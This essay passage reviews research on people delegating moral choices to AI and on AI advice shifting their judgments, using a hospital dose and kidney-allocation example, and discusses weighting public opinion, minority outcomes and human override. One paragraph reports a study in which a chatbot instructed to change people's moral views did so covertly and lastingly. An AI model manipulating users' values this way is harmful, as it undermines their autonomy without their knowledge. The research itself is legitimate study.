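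Another important limit of the delegation experiments is that the human delegate was always another participant, not an expert. Someone who would rather leave a donation to an AI than to a stranger might still prefer a charity worker to the AI, just as a patient might prefer a doctor to a robot. In the donation experiments, at least seven in ten people kept the choice for themselves, whoever the delegate was.

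Doctors and patients may also disagree about whether a machine should decide. Hüholt and Szech describe an earlier experiment about a fictional layoff, in which the people affected preferred a human to decide. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating to AI was to ease the burden of responsibility. A doctor who has to choose between Vera and Tom might be glad to leave the decision to the robot, even if both patients would rather the doctor made it.

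Delegating a choice to a machine leaves open who should be held responsible for the result. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Nils Köbis, who studies how people delegate to AI, argues that users remain responsible for unethical behaviour they encourage in a machine. He also argues that developers and the design of the system matter.

Hospitals might try to keep doctors responsible by having them review the robot's reasons. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments in which 393 and 492 people saw an AI's decision and could choose to read an explanation. Most read it, but those who most wanted to defend their own views were less likely to, especially when the AI's decision contradicted their judgment. A doctor who would have given the dose to Vera might therefore overrule the robot without finding out why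 it chose Tom.

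## Do people take moral advice from machines, and does it change their own choices?

People say they trust human moral advisers more than AI ones, but in most experiments both change people's choices by about the same amount. This makes agreement with a robot harder to measure, since people who see the robot's choice before answering a survey may agree with it because it influenced them.

### A chatbot that most people agreed with either way

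Moral advice from a machine can have a large effect on people's judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 1,269 people from an online panel judged whether it is right to push someone onto the track in the footbridge dilemma. They first read advice for or against pushing, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", with or without reasons. The table shows how many people's judgments matched the advice.

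| Adviser | Matched advice to push | Matched advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 73% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 77% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 82% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 81% |

A researcher who ran only half of this experiment could report either that at least 70% of people agree with ChatGPT that pushing is right or that at least 73% agree with it that pushing is wrong, depending on which half they ran.

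We can estimate how much the advice inflated agreement even though no group answered without advice. Suppose a share *p* of people would favour pushing without advice, and advice persuades a share *s* of those who would otherwise disagree with it. Agreement is then *p* + (1 - *p*)*s* when the advice is to push and (1 - *p*) + *ps* when it is not to push. These add up to 1 + *s*, whatever *p* is. For ChatGPT with reasons, the two agreement rates were 70% and 73%, which add up to 143%, so the advice persuaded about 43% of the people who would have disagreed. It raised agreement by 21.5 points on average. The calculation assumes that advice is equally persuasive in both directions, which may not be true.

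The effect would probably be smaller in other dilemmas. The researchers chose this one because advice about it had been surprisingly influential in their earlier work. They also counted only people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice.

### Asking before and after

Researchers can separate agreement from influence by recording people's own choices first, then asking again after showing them the machine's choice. Suppose 60 of 100 nurses would give the dose to Tom, and 5 of the other 40 switch to him after learning that the robot chose him too. Initial agreement with the robot's verdict is 60%, and its influence is 5 nurses in 40. A survey that asked only at the end would show 65% agreement.

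*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) used this method with 356 people recruited through the University of Regensburg. They chose an option in each of four dilemmas, two about sacrificing someone and two about everyday matters such as helping a neighbour. They then read two sentences of advice, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to choose the same option again. When the advice opposed their first choice, people switched in 36 of 275 cases (13%) if it was labelled as ChatGPT's and in 49 of 294 (17%) if it was labelled as a participant's. That difference could be due to chance.

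Some people change their answers for no obvious reason. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff estimated that 7% of people who first chose the selfish option switched even when the advice supported their choice, compared with 24% when it opposed their choice. Among people who first chose the generous option, 3% switched when the advice supported their choice and 5% when it opposed it. So the advice changed selfish choices much more than generous ones.

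Wolff also cites earlier research in which people gave advice less weight if they had already decided. Asking people before and after the advice therefore gives an accurate agreement rate but may underestimate how much a robot would influence someone who heard its advice before deciding. To measure that influence, researchers need a separate group that receives no advice.

### Three months with a robot teammate

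In most experiments on advice, the adviser is a stranger or an unfamiliar machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a human. Both advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

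The cadets then considered a war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Instead of a yes-or-no question, they had five options:

| Option | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| 1. Sacrifice all the soldiers and save all the civilians | 6 million |
| 2. Sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3. Sacrifice some of each | 5 million |
| 4. Sacrifice most of the civilians and save most of the soldiers | 5 million |
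| 5. Sacrifice all the civilians and save all the soldiers | 4 million |

After their first choice, the cadets read their teammate's advice to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and chose again. The teammate then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and the cadets chose a third time.

After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%) changed their choice. In both groups the median choice moved from option 2 to option 3. After the second advice, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their choice again, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less.

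These figures show that the robot influenced cadets, but not that half of them came to agree with it. A cadet who moved from option 2 to option 3 counts as having changed their choice, even though the robot recommended option 5. A scale with several steps can detect small changes of mind that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it also makes "changed their choice" a weaker result.

The figures for the robot and human groups were nearly identical, but with only 21 cadets in the human group, the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choices even without it. Everyone also received the two pieces of advice in the same order, so the second may have had a more lasting effect either because it suited the cadets' values or because it came last.

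Many cadets with a robot adviser said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human adviser expressed no such general distrust, though one called his adviser an idiot and another could not remember who the adviser was. The advice itself may have mattered more than the relationship, even after three months.

The effect of advice may last longer when nobody argues for the other side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments. Their ratings moved in the intended direction (*d* = 0.74 to 1.58), and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their ratings. The participants did not realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and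 they found the two chatbots equally convincing.

### Outnumbered by robots

A person on a ward with several machines might also feel outnumbered. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* offers some evidence from a picture-matching experiment with two robots, although it did not involve a moral dilemma. The 17 participants saw pictures that represented human values, and the researchers deliberately used pairs of keywords that fitted the pictures about equally well.

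Participants changed 22.7% of their first answers when both robots disagreed with them (15 of 66 trials). When only one robot disagreed, they changed 2.8% for one robot and 1.0% for the other (4 of 204 trials in total). Nobody changed their answer when neither robot disagreed.

The two robots chose the same keyword in 153 trials. Participants' first answers matched the robots' choice in 87 of these (57%), and their final answers matched it in 102 (67%). Recording only the final answers would have overstated agreement by ten points.

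Whenever one robot disagreed with a participant, the other supported the participant's answer, so the low figures for a single robot don't show that one robot has little influence on its own. People might give way more often to a lone robot if nobody else took their side. The experiment also had no comparison group with people in place of the robots, so it can't show whether two people would have been more persuasive than two robots.

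*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of people and a machine on answers to trolley-style moral dilemmas. Some of the 165 participants answered alone as a control group. Others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answers, or heard those answers from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. The supposed AI had about as much influence as the six actors when it gave a sentence or two of reasons, and less when it gave only answers. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group with the actors averaged 1.12, the group whose AI gave reasons averaged 1.23, and the group whose AI gave only answers averaged 1.56.

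Reasons mattered in that experiment but not in the one by Krügel and colleagues. This may be because people need a reason before they accept an answer that most others would reject, and both answers to the footbridge case have many supporters.

### Forecasts that change the choice

A machine can influence people without recommending anything. In two experiments published in 2022, online workers chose between pairs of patients who needed a kidney. They saw whether each patient had once donated a kidney, how long they had waited, and how severe their disease was. Some workers also saw a forecast of each patient's chance of surviving five years after the transplant.

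The forecasts changed how much the other facts mattered to people, even when both patients had the same chance of survival. In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the forecasts as coming from either an AI system or a doctor. People relied more on forecasts labelled as AI and gave less weight to the other facts when they saw them. The researchers suggest that people may treat an AI forecast as a summary of everything else known about the patient. Most of the difference between the two labels came from workers under 40, though the researchers did not design the study to test the effect of age.

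Asking people for their choice before and after they hear the robot's can miss some of the robot's influence. Suppose Tom's 75% and Vera's 25% come from the robot's own software. A nurse who sees those numbers may think less about Vera's urgency and choose Tom before the robot announces its choice, so her first answer would already reflect the robot's influence. To detect this, researchers could give some nurses the same odds and say that a doctor estimated them. Relying on a forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good one contains useful information.

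In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Conitzer and colleagues gave participants random feedback on their decisions about kidney patients and told them it came from an AI. The researchers found some evidence that the feedback changed participants' judgments about who should receive a kidney.

### Distrusting the adviser and following the advice

People still say they would rather have a human adviser. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), which reports the University of Kent studies mentioned earlier, also compared trust in human and AI advisers. In the first study, 1,008 people in the UK read advice about sacrificial dilemmas from either humans or AI systems. Across the studies, people trusted human advisers more than AI ones that gave identical advice. They were especially wary of advisers, human or AI, who recommended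 the utilitarian choice.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether this distrust makes machine advice less persuasive. They gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others, telling some that it came from a language model and others that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice was equally persuasive from either source. In a second study, a model that had just given irrelevant advice was as persuasive as one that had given sensible advice. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

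*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They too generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

People can follow advice from an adviser they distrust, just to escape a difficult choice. Krügel and colleagues found signs that people justify following such advice to themselves afterwards. Their participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the "moral advisor" (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). But those who had followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated it as more plausible than others rated the same words from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79).

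Seeing the advice can also reduce the distrust. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. In a blind test, people preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026). In another experiment with 642 people, reported in an earlier version of the research, 72.6% wanted a human adviser before seeing any advice. The figure was 53.2% after people saw the advice with its source, and 46.3% after they saw it without the source. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

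Appiah thought ChatGPT had done well partly because its training had led it to a "cultural average". If so, some people who seem to follow the AI's advice may already have agreed with it, which is another reason to record their answers before they see the advice.

### How much could advice inflate agreement?

The possible inflation in measured agreement depends on how many people disagree at first. If a share *a* of people would agree with the robot without hearing from it, and the robot persuades a share *s* of the rest, measured agreement becomes *a* + (1 - *a*)*s*. The formula leaves out anyone who moves away from the robot's choice. The table applies three of the estimates above to different starting levels of agreement.

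| Share of dissenters won over | True agreement 30% | True agreement 60% | True agreement 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Wolff, advice from ChatGPT) | 39% | 65% | 91% |
| 23% (two robots, picture task) | 46% | 69% | 92% |
| 43% (Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT with reasons) | 60% | 77% | 94% |

Advice makes little difference when nearly everyone already agrees. The danger is greatest when a robot sides with the minority. At the highest estimate, a choice that only 30% of people would have made themselves appears to have 60% support.

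None of these estimates comes from a study in which a robot recommended one patient over another, so the true figure for Vera and Tom could be higher or lower. Wolff found that people more readily accepted advice to be generous or to avoid harming someone than advice to be selfish or to sacrifice someone. With one dose and two patients, neither choice is selfish or involves killing anyone, so it isn't clear which recommendation would be more persuasive.

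Showing people a robot's or doctor's choice before asking whether they agree should distort comparisons between the two less than it distorts the agreement rates themselves. If both persuade people about equally, both rates rise by a similar amount. The kidney studies that compared language models with people avoid this problem because the people had made their choices without seeing the models' answers. But if a hospital announces its robot's decision before asking staff whether they agree, the announcement could inflate their agreement.

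## Whose values should the machine follow, and should public agreement decide?

Before a machine can allocate kidneys, someone has to decide how much urgency, survival and other factors should count. Public agreement is a good guide to what the machine should ignore, because most people reject the same few considerations, such as race. It is much less reliable in close cases, where people change their own answers, the same minority can keep losing, and the result depends on what researchers ask.

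### Applying values and setting them

A hospital that lets a machine apply values people have set is delegating a task. Letting the machine or its makers set the values too is value delegation. Suppose Vera and Tom both need a kidney, and the hospital scores patients from 0 to 100 for urgency and for chance of survival after a transplant. Vera scores 90 for urgency and 25 for survival, and Tom scores 40 and 75. The machine multiplies each score by a fixed weight and gives the kidney to the patient with the higher total.

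| Weight on urgency | Weight on survival | Vera's total | Tom's total | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 64 | 54 | Vera |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5 | 57.5 | Tie |
| 40% | 60% | 51 | 61 | Tom |

Whoever sets the weights decides this case before Vera and Tom arrive. If the hospital's committee debated the weights, the machine applies the committee's values. But if an engineer at the manufacturer entered 40 and 60 because the software required two numbers, the hospital has let the engineer choose for it, perhaps without noticing.

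The manufacturer could instead train a system on the committee's past decisions. The system would learn patterns that predict which patients the committee chose and apply them to new patients, without anyone setting the weights. The values would come from the committee, but the committee never adopted them as a policy and might not recognise them. For example, if the committee often chose patients with a spouse at home to help with their medication, the system might favour married people.

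AI leaders argued over a much larger version of this question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to AI far more capable than people. It also reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep agency over the future. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should answer to democratic processes and that governing society is different from completing a task.

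### Fixed weights or past decisions?

Fixed weights are easy to check. The hospital can tell Vera's brother why Tom got the kidney, and a committee that changes its mind can change a weight. But a fixed rule ignores every fact left out of it, and it isn't always as open as it could be. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set the weights for these exchanges ad hoc and in ways that outsiders can't follow.

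A trained system can use combinations of facts that no committee would think to write down, and may predict survival better. But it can also repeat the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learns from. A system trained on the decisions of the Seattle dialysis committees would probably have favoured churchgoers. There may also be too little data on some patients. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, that transplant databases underrepresent some groups, such as ethnic minorities.

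Researchers disagree about whether a trained system's choices need to be explainable. Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, since doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, reply that patients who compete for a scarce treatment are also owed a fair procedure. If nobody can explain a decision, it is hard to detect bias or hold anyone to account.

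London's argument works well for predictions, because a hospital can check a year later whether Tom survived. There is no such check on whether Tom should have had the kidney, so a trained system can be "accurate" about that only by matching past committees' decisions, which may have been wrong. A hospital could therefore use a trained system to estimate each patient's odds of survival, and fixed weights to set how much those odds count.

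### What people want from a kidney machine

People care how a machine reasons even when it makes the choices they would make. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, surveyed 150 Americans online and excluded eight who answered unusually fast or slowly. Participants imagined running a hospital that uses AI to allocate kidneys when it is short of staff. They ranked six systems, and the researchers told them to assume all six were equally good at matching the decisions they would make themselves, given enough time and information.

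Most participants' first choice was a system that reasons much as they would want to, is easy to understand and lets them modify its reasoning. The same system without the option to modify it came second. A system that they could understand and modify, but that reasons very differently from them, came third. So people would rather give up the ability to modify a system than accept one that reasons very differently from them.

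The survey may have encouraged this ranking by describing the unfamiliar reasoning as very different from "the one you would want to use". None of the six options was a human, so the ranking also can't show whether people wanted an AI at all.

Participants also rated individual qualities they might want in AI that allocates kidneys and in self-driving cars. Most called accuracy essential. More than a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide much as they would, and about another quarter called this very desirable. More than half gave one of those two ratings to truthful explanations, to being able to adjust the AI's reasoning, and to correcting biases they would be prone to themselves. These wishes can conflict, because a machine can't both copy a person's reasoning and correct the biases in it unless somebody says which parts are biases.

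It also matters who gets to modify the machine. The survey put participants in the administrator's role, so they could make an adjustable machine follow their own values. Vera might prefer a machine that the administrator can't adjust.

Interviews give a better idea of what such a machine would have to copy. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans who imagined joining a hospital committee writing new rules for who gets a kidney. They discussed which facts about patients should count and talked through three pairs of patients.

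Researchers who model moral choices often give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results, as in the table above. Many of the interviewees said this came closest to what they were doing, though they couldn't give exact weights. But their reasoning often didn't fit the formula. Half of them used thresholds or something similar. One person considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. A fixed weight per child would count the second child as much as the first. Others thought a patient's children mattered only if they were young.

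Thirteen of the 20 people thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare them the guilt. Another worried that machines "don't think like me". Twenty people are too few to show how common these views are.

Neither study directly tested whether people think a machine or its makers should be allowed to set the values. The closest evidence comes from the experiment about a clothing company, in which people leaned more towards a human for setting ethical standards than for checking that the company met them.

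### The argument from public agreement

If people reason so differently, one way to settle on a rule is to count their opinions. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Allocation rules bind everyone, including people who would have chosen different rules.
2. No principle for choosing between patients is beyond dispute.
3. Researchers can measure people's judgments.
4. The machine should therefore follow those judgments.

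Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that uses public judgments to resolve moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Since even ethicists can't agree on principles, they proposed using people's judgments instead. They took about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, estimated each visitor's preferences, and combined the estimates into one model of society's preferences. When a car faces a new dilemma, the model predicts how the visitors would rank the options, and a voting rule chooses one. The car would use this system only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

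Combining many people's views may cancel out their individual mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their statistical model, the same option wins or ties for first place under all the common voting rules. So supporters of the approach don't have to agree on a voting rule first.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that counting opinions still involves moral choices, but makes them harder to see. Somebody has to decide who votes, how to measure their views and how to combine them. The proof about voting rules helps with combining views, as long as the model describes people well, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whom to ask. Visitors to a website about car crashes have no special claim to decide who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues say a real kidney system would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.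 They are unsure of the right mix, since medical training doesn't seem to help anyone judge how much a patient's small children should count.

The first premise is hard to deny, since anyone might need a kidney and nobody can opt out of the rules. That is a good reason to give everyone a say, but not necessarily to let the majority always decide.

### Prejudice, and what a machine should ignore

The second premise is too strong as stated, although it fits the four-country ventilator survey, in which many people rejected every criterion for ranking patients and many others accepted all of them. If 60% of a town wanted white patients to be treated first, hardly anyone who favours public agreement would want the machine to comply. Supporters of the argument therefore rely on at least one principle that they would not put to a vote.

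People's real preferences can also be awkward to follow. In the Moral Machine's car crash scenarios, visitors leaned towards sparing people of higher status, a preference few hospitals would be willing to write into policy.

One reply is to filter preferences before counting them. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions for and 10 against, health habits such as diet and drug use got 53 for and 5 against, and criminal record got only 9 for and 4 against. The researchers kept age, health habits and general health, which had by far the most support, and then asked other people to choose between patients. The descriptions of the patients didn't mention race, so nobody could favour a patient because of it. A later team compared these people's choices with the rankings of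 language models.

The filter works only if people reject their own prejudices when asked about them directly. They seem to do so for race, since almost all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Age is a harder case because it passed the filter easily, even though some interviewees regarded choosing by age as discrimination. It passed easily partly because the researchers had used it as an example.

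A fact that people accept as a basis for decisions can also act as a proxy for one they reject. A policy of saving the most lives can disadvantage people of colour without mentioning race, and the Americans who read about such a policy preferred to change it. A filter should therefore cover who loses under a rule as well as which facts the rule uses.

Freedman and colleagues also limited how much public opinion could decide. Their software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the public's weights only to choose between solutions of that size. For example, if two patients could each swap donors with the same third patient, the weights would decide which one did. Public preferences could change who got a kidney but never reduce the number of people who did. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they kept the patients in the same order.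 But compared with having no priorities, using weights greatly raised or lowered the chances of a transplant for pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

### Answers that change

Measuring people's judgments is harder than the third premise suggests, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), just over 400 people chose between pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used a similar method with groups of 30 and 82 people.

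People's inconsistent answers limit how often a machine can agree with even one person. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a machine that knows that answer can match them only 80% of the time.

Not all changes in a person's choices are mistakes. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers think a machine should follow a real change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it is hard to tell which has happened by looking only at the choices. Someone who stops considering a patient's dependents may have thought carefully about fairness or may just want to finish the survey.

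Deliberation could help, because people reveal what a choice is based on when they explain it. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an earlier view, some while giving their reasons. A hospital could ask a panel of citizens to hear from patients and doctors, debate the weights and then set them. But in the experiments on moral advice, people often followed advice even when it came without reasons, so whoever chose the speakers could steer the panel.

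Stable answers would still show only how many people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90% of people choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. A hospital that used these percentages directly as weights would make that mistake.

Researchers also have to choose whose conduct to ask about. Chen and Xie distinguish three standards a machine could follow: what people want a human to do in the same situation, what they want a machine to do, and what they want the engineers who program it to do. Support for diverting the mine train fell by roughly ten percentage points when the story mentioned engineers. A similar fall would reduce a 55% majority for giving Tom the dose to 45%.

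For a hospital robot, asking about the engineers seems most honest, since people design the robot and decide what it should do. But Chen and Xie didn't test whether people judge engineers who write explicit rules differently from engineers who train a system on data. Kidney patients could encounter either kind of system, so researchers should specify in their surveys which one they mean.

### Minorities who keep losing

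If a machine follows public agreement, the same people can be outvoted every time. Suppose 70% of a town care only about survival and 30% care only about urgency. If the machine always sides with the majority, the 30% lose whenever survival and urgency conflict.

Averaging the two groups' weights helps the minority a little. The machine then gives survival 70% of the weight and urgency 30%, so it chooses the more urgent patient only if the gap in urgency is more than 7/3 times the gap in survival. If gaps of every size up to 100 points are equally likely, the minority, which makes up 30% of the town, gets its way in about 21% of disputed cases.

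Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed averaging people's preferences in a simple model with two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. Even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When people misreport their preferences to influence the average, there may be no stable outcome. If there is a stable outcome of the kind the researchers studied, the majority wins every dispute.

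A talk titled *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues for adding randomness to such systems. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. In this town, the machine could side with the urgency group in a random 30% of disputed cases. The minority would then get its share, but the machine would match only 58% of people on average (0.7² + 0.3²) instead of 70%. Many people would also dislike the randomness, since they tend to rate lotteries as unfair.

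### Published weights and human override

Some philosophers would reject letting public agreement decide even if researchers could measure everyone's views perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that human preferences should be the basic standard for AI. According to the summary in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing does not adequately justify a machine's controversial choices or make them politically legitimate. They make the same criticism of training AI on human feedback or on a written set of principles.

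Surveys lack much of what makes people accept losing an election. Respondents may not know that they are setting policy, and they can't vote out whoever used their answers. Publishing the weights would fix part of this. People who want urgency to count for more could see that it counts for 30%, campaign for 40%, and check whether the hospital used the published weights. This is harder with a system trained on past decisions, which may have no weights that anyone can read.

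The liver survey found that human override is a popular safeguard. Kourounis and colleagues likewise want AI to support transplant staff rather than replace them, and want patients to help design it. They note that European Union rules require human oversight for most AI systems used in transplantation.

An override helps most when a case contains something the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee, such as a patient who has just caught a serious infection. It is riskier when the doctor only disagrees with the weights. If doctors can overrule the machine whenever they like, their values replace the public's, and Vera's brother has the same worry about golf as before. The hospital could ask doctors to record a reason for each override and have someone outside the ward review it. A new fact about the patient would justify overruling the machine, while an objection to the weights would go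 back to the people who set them.
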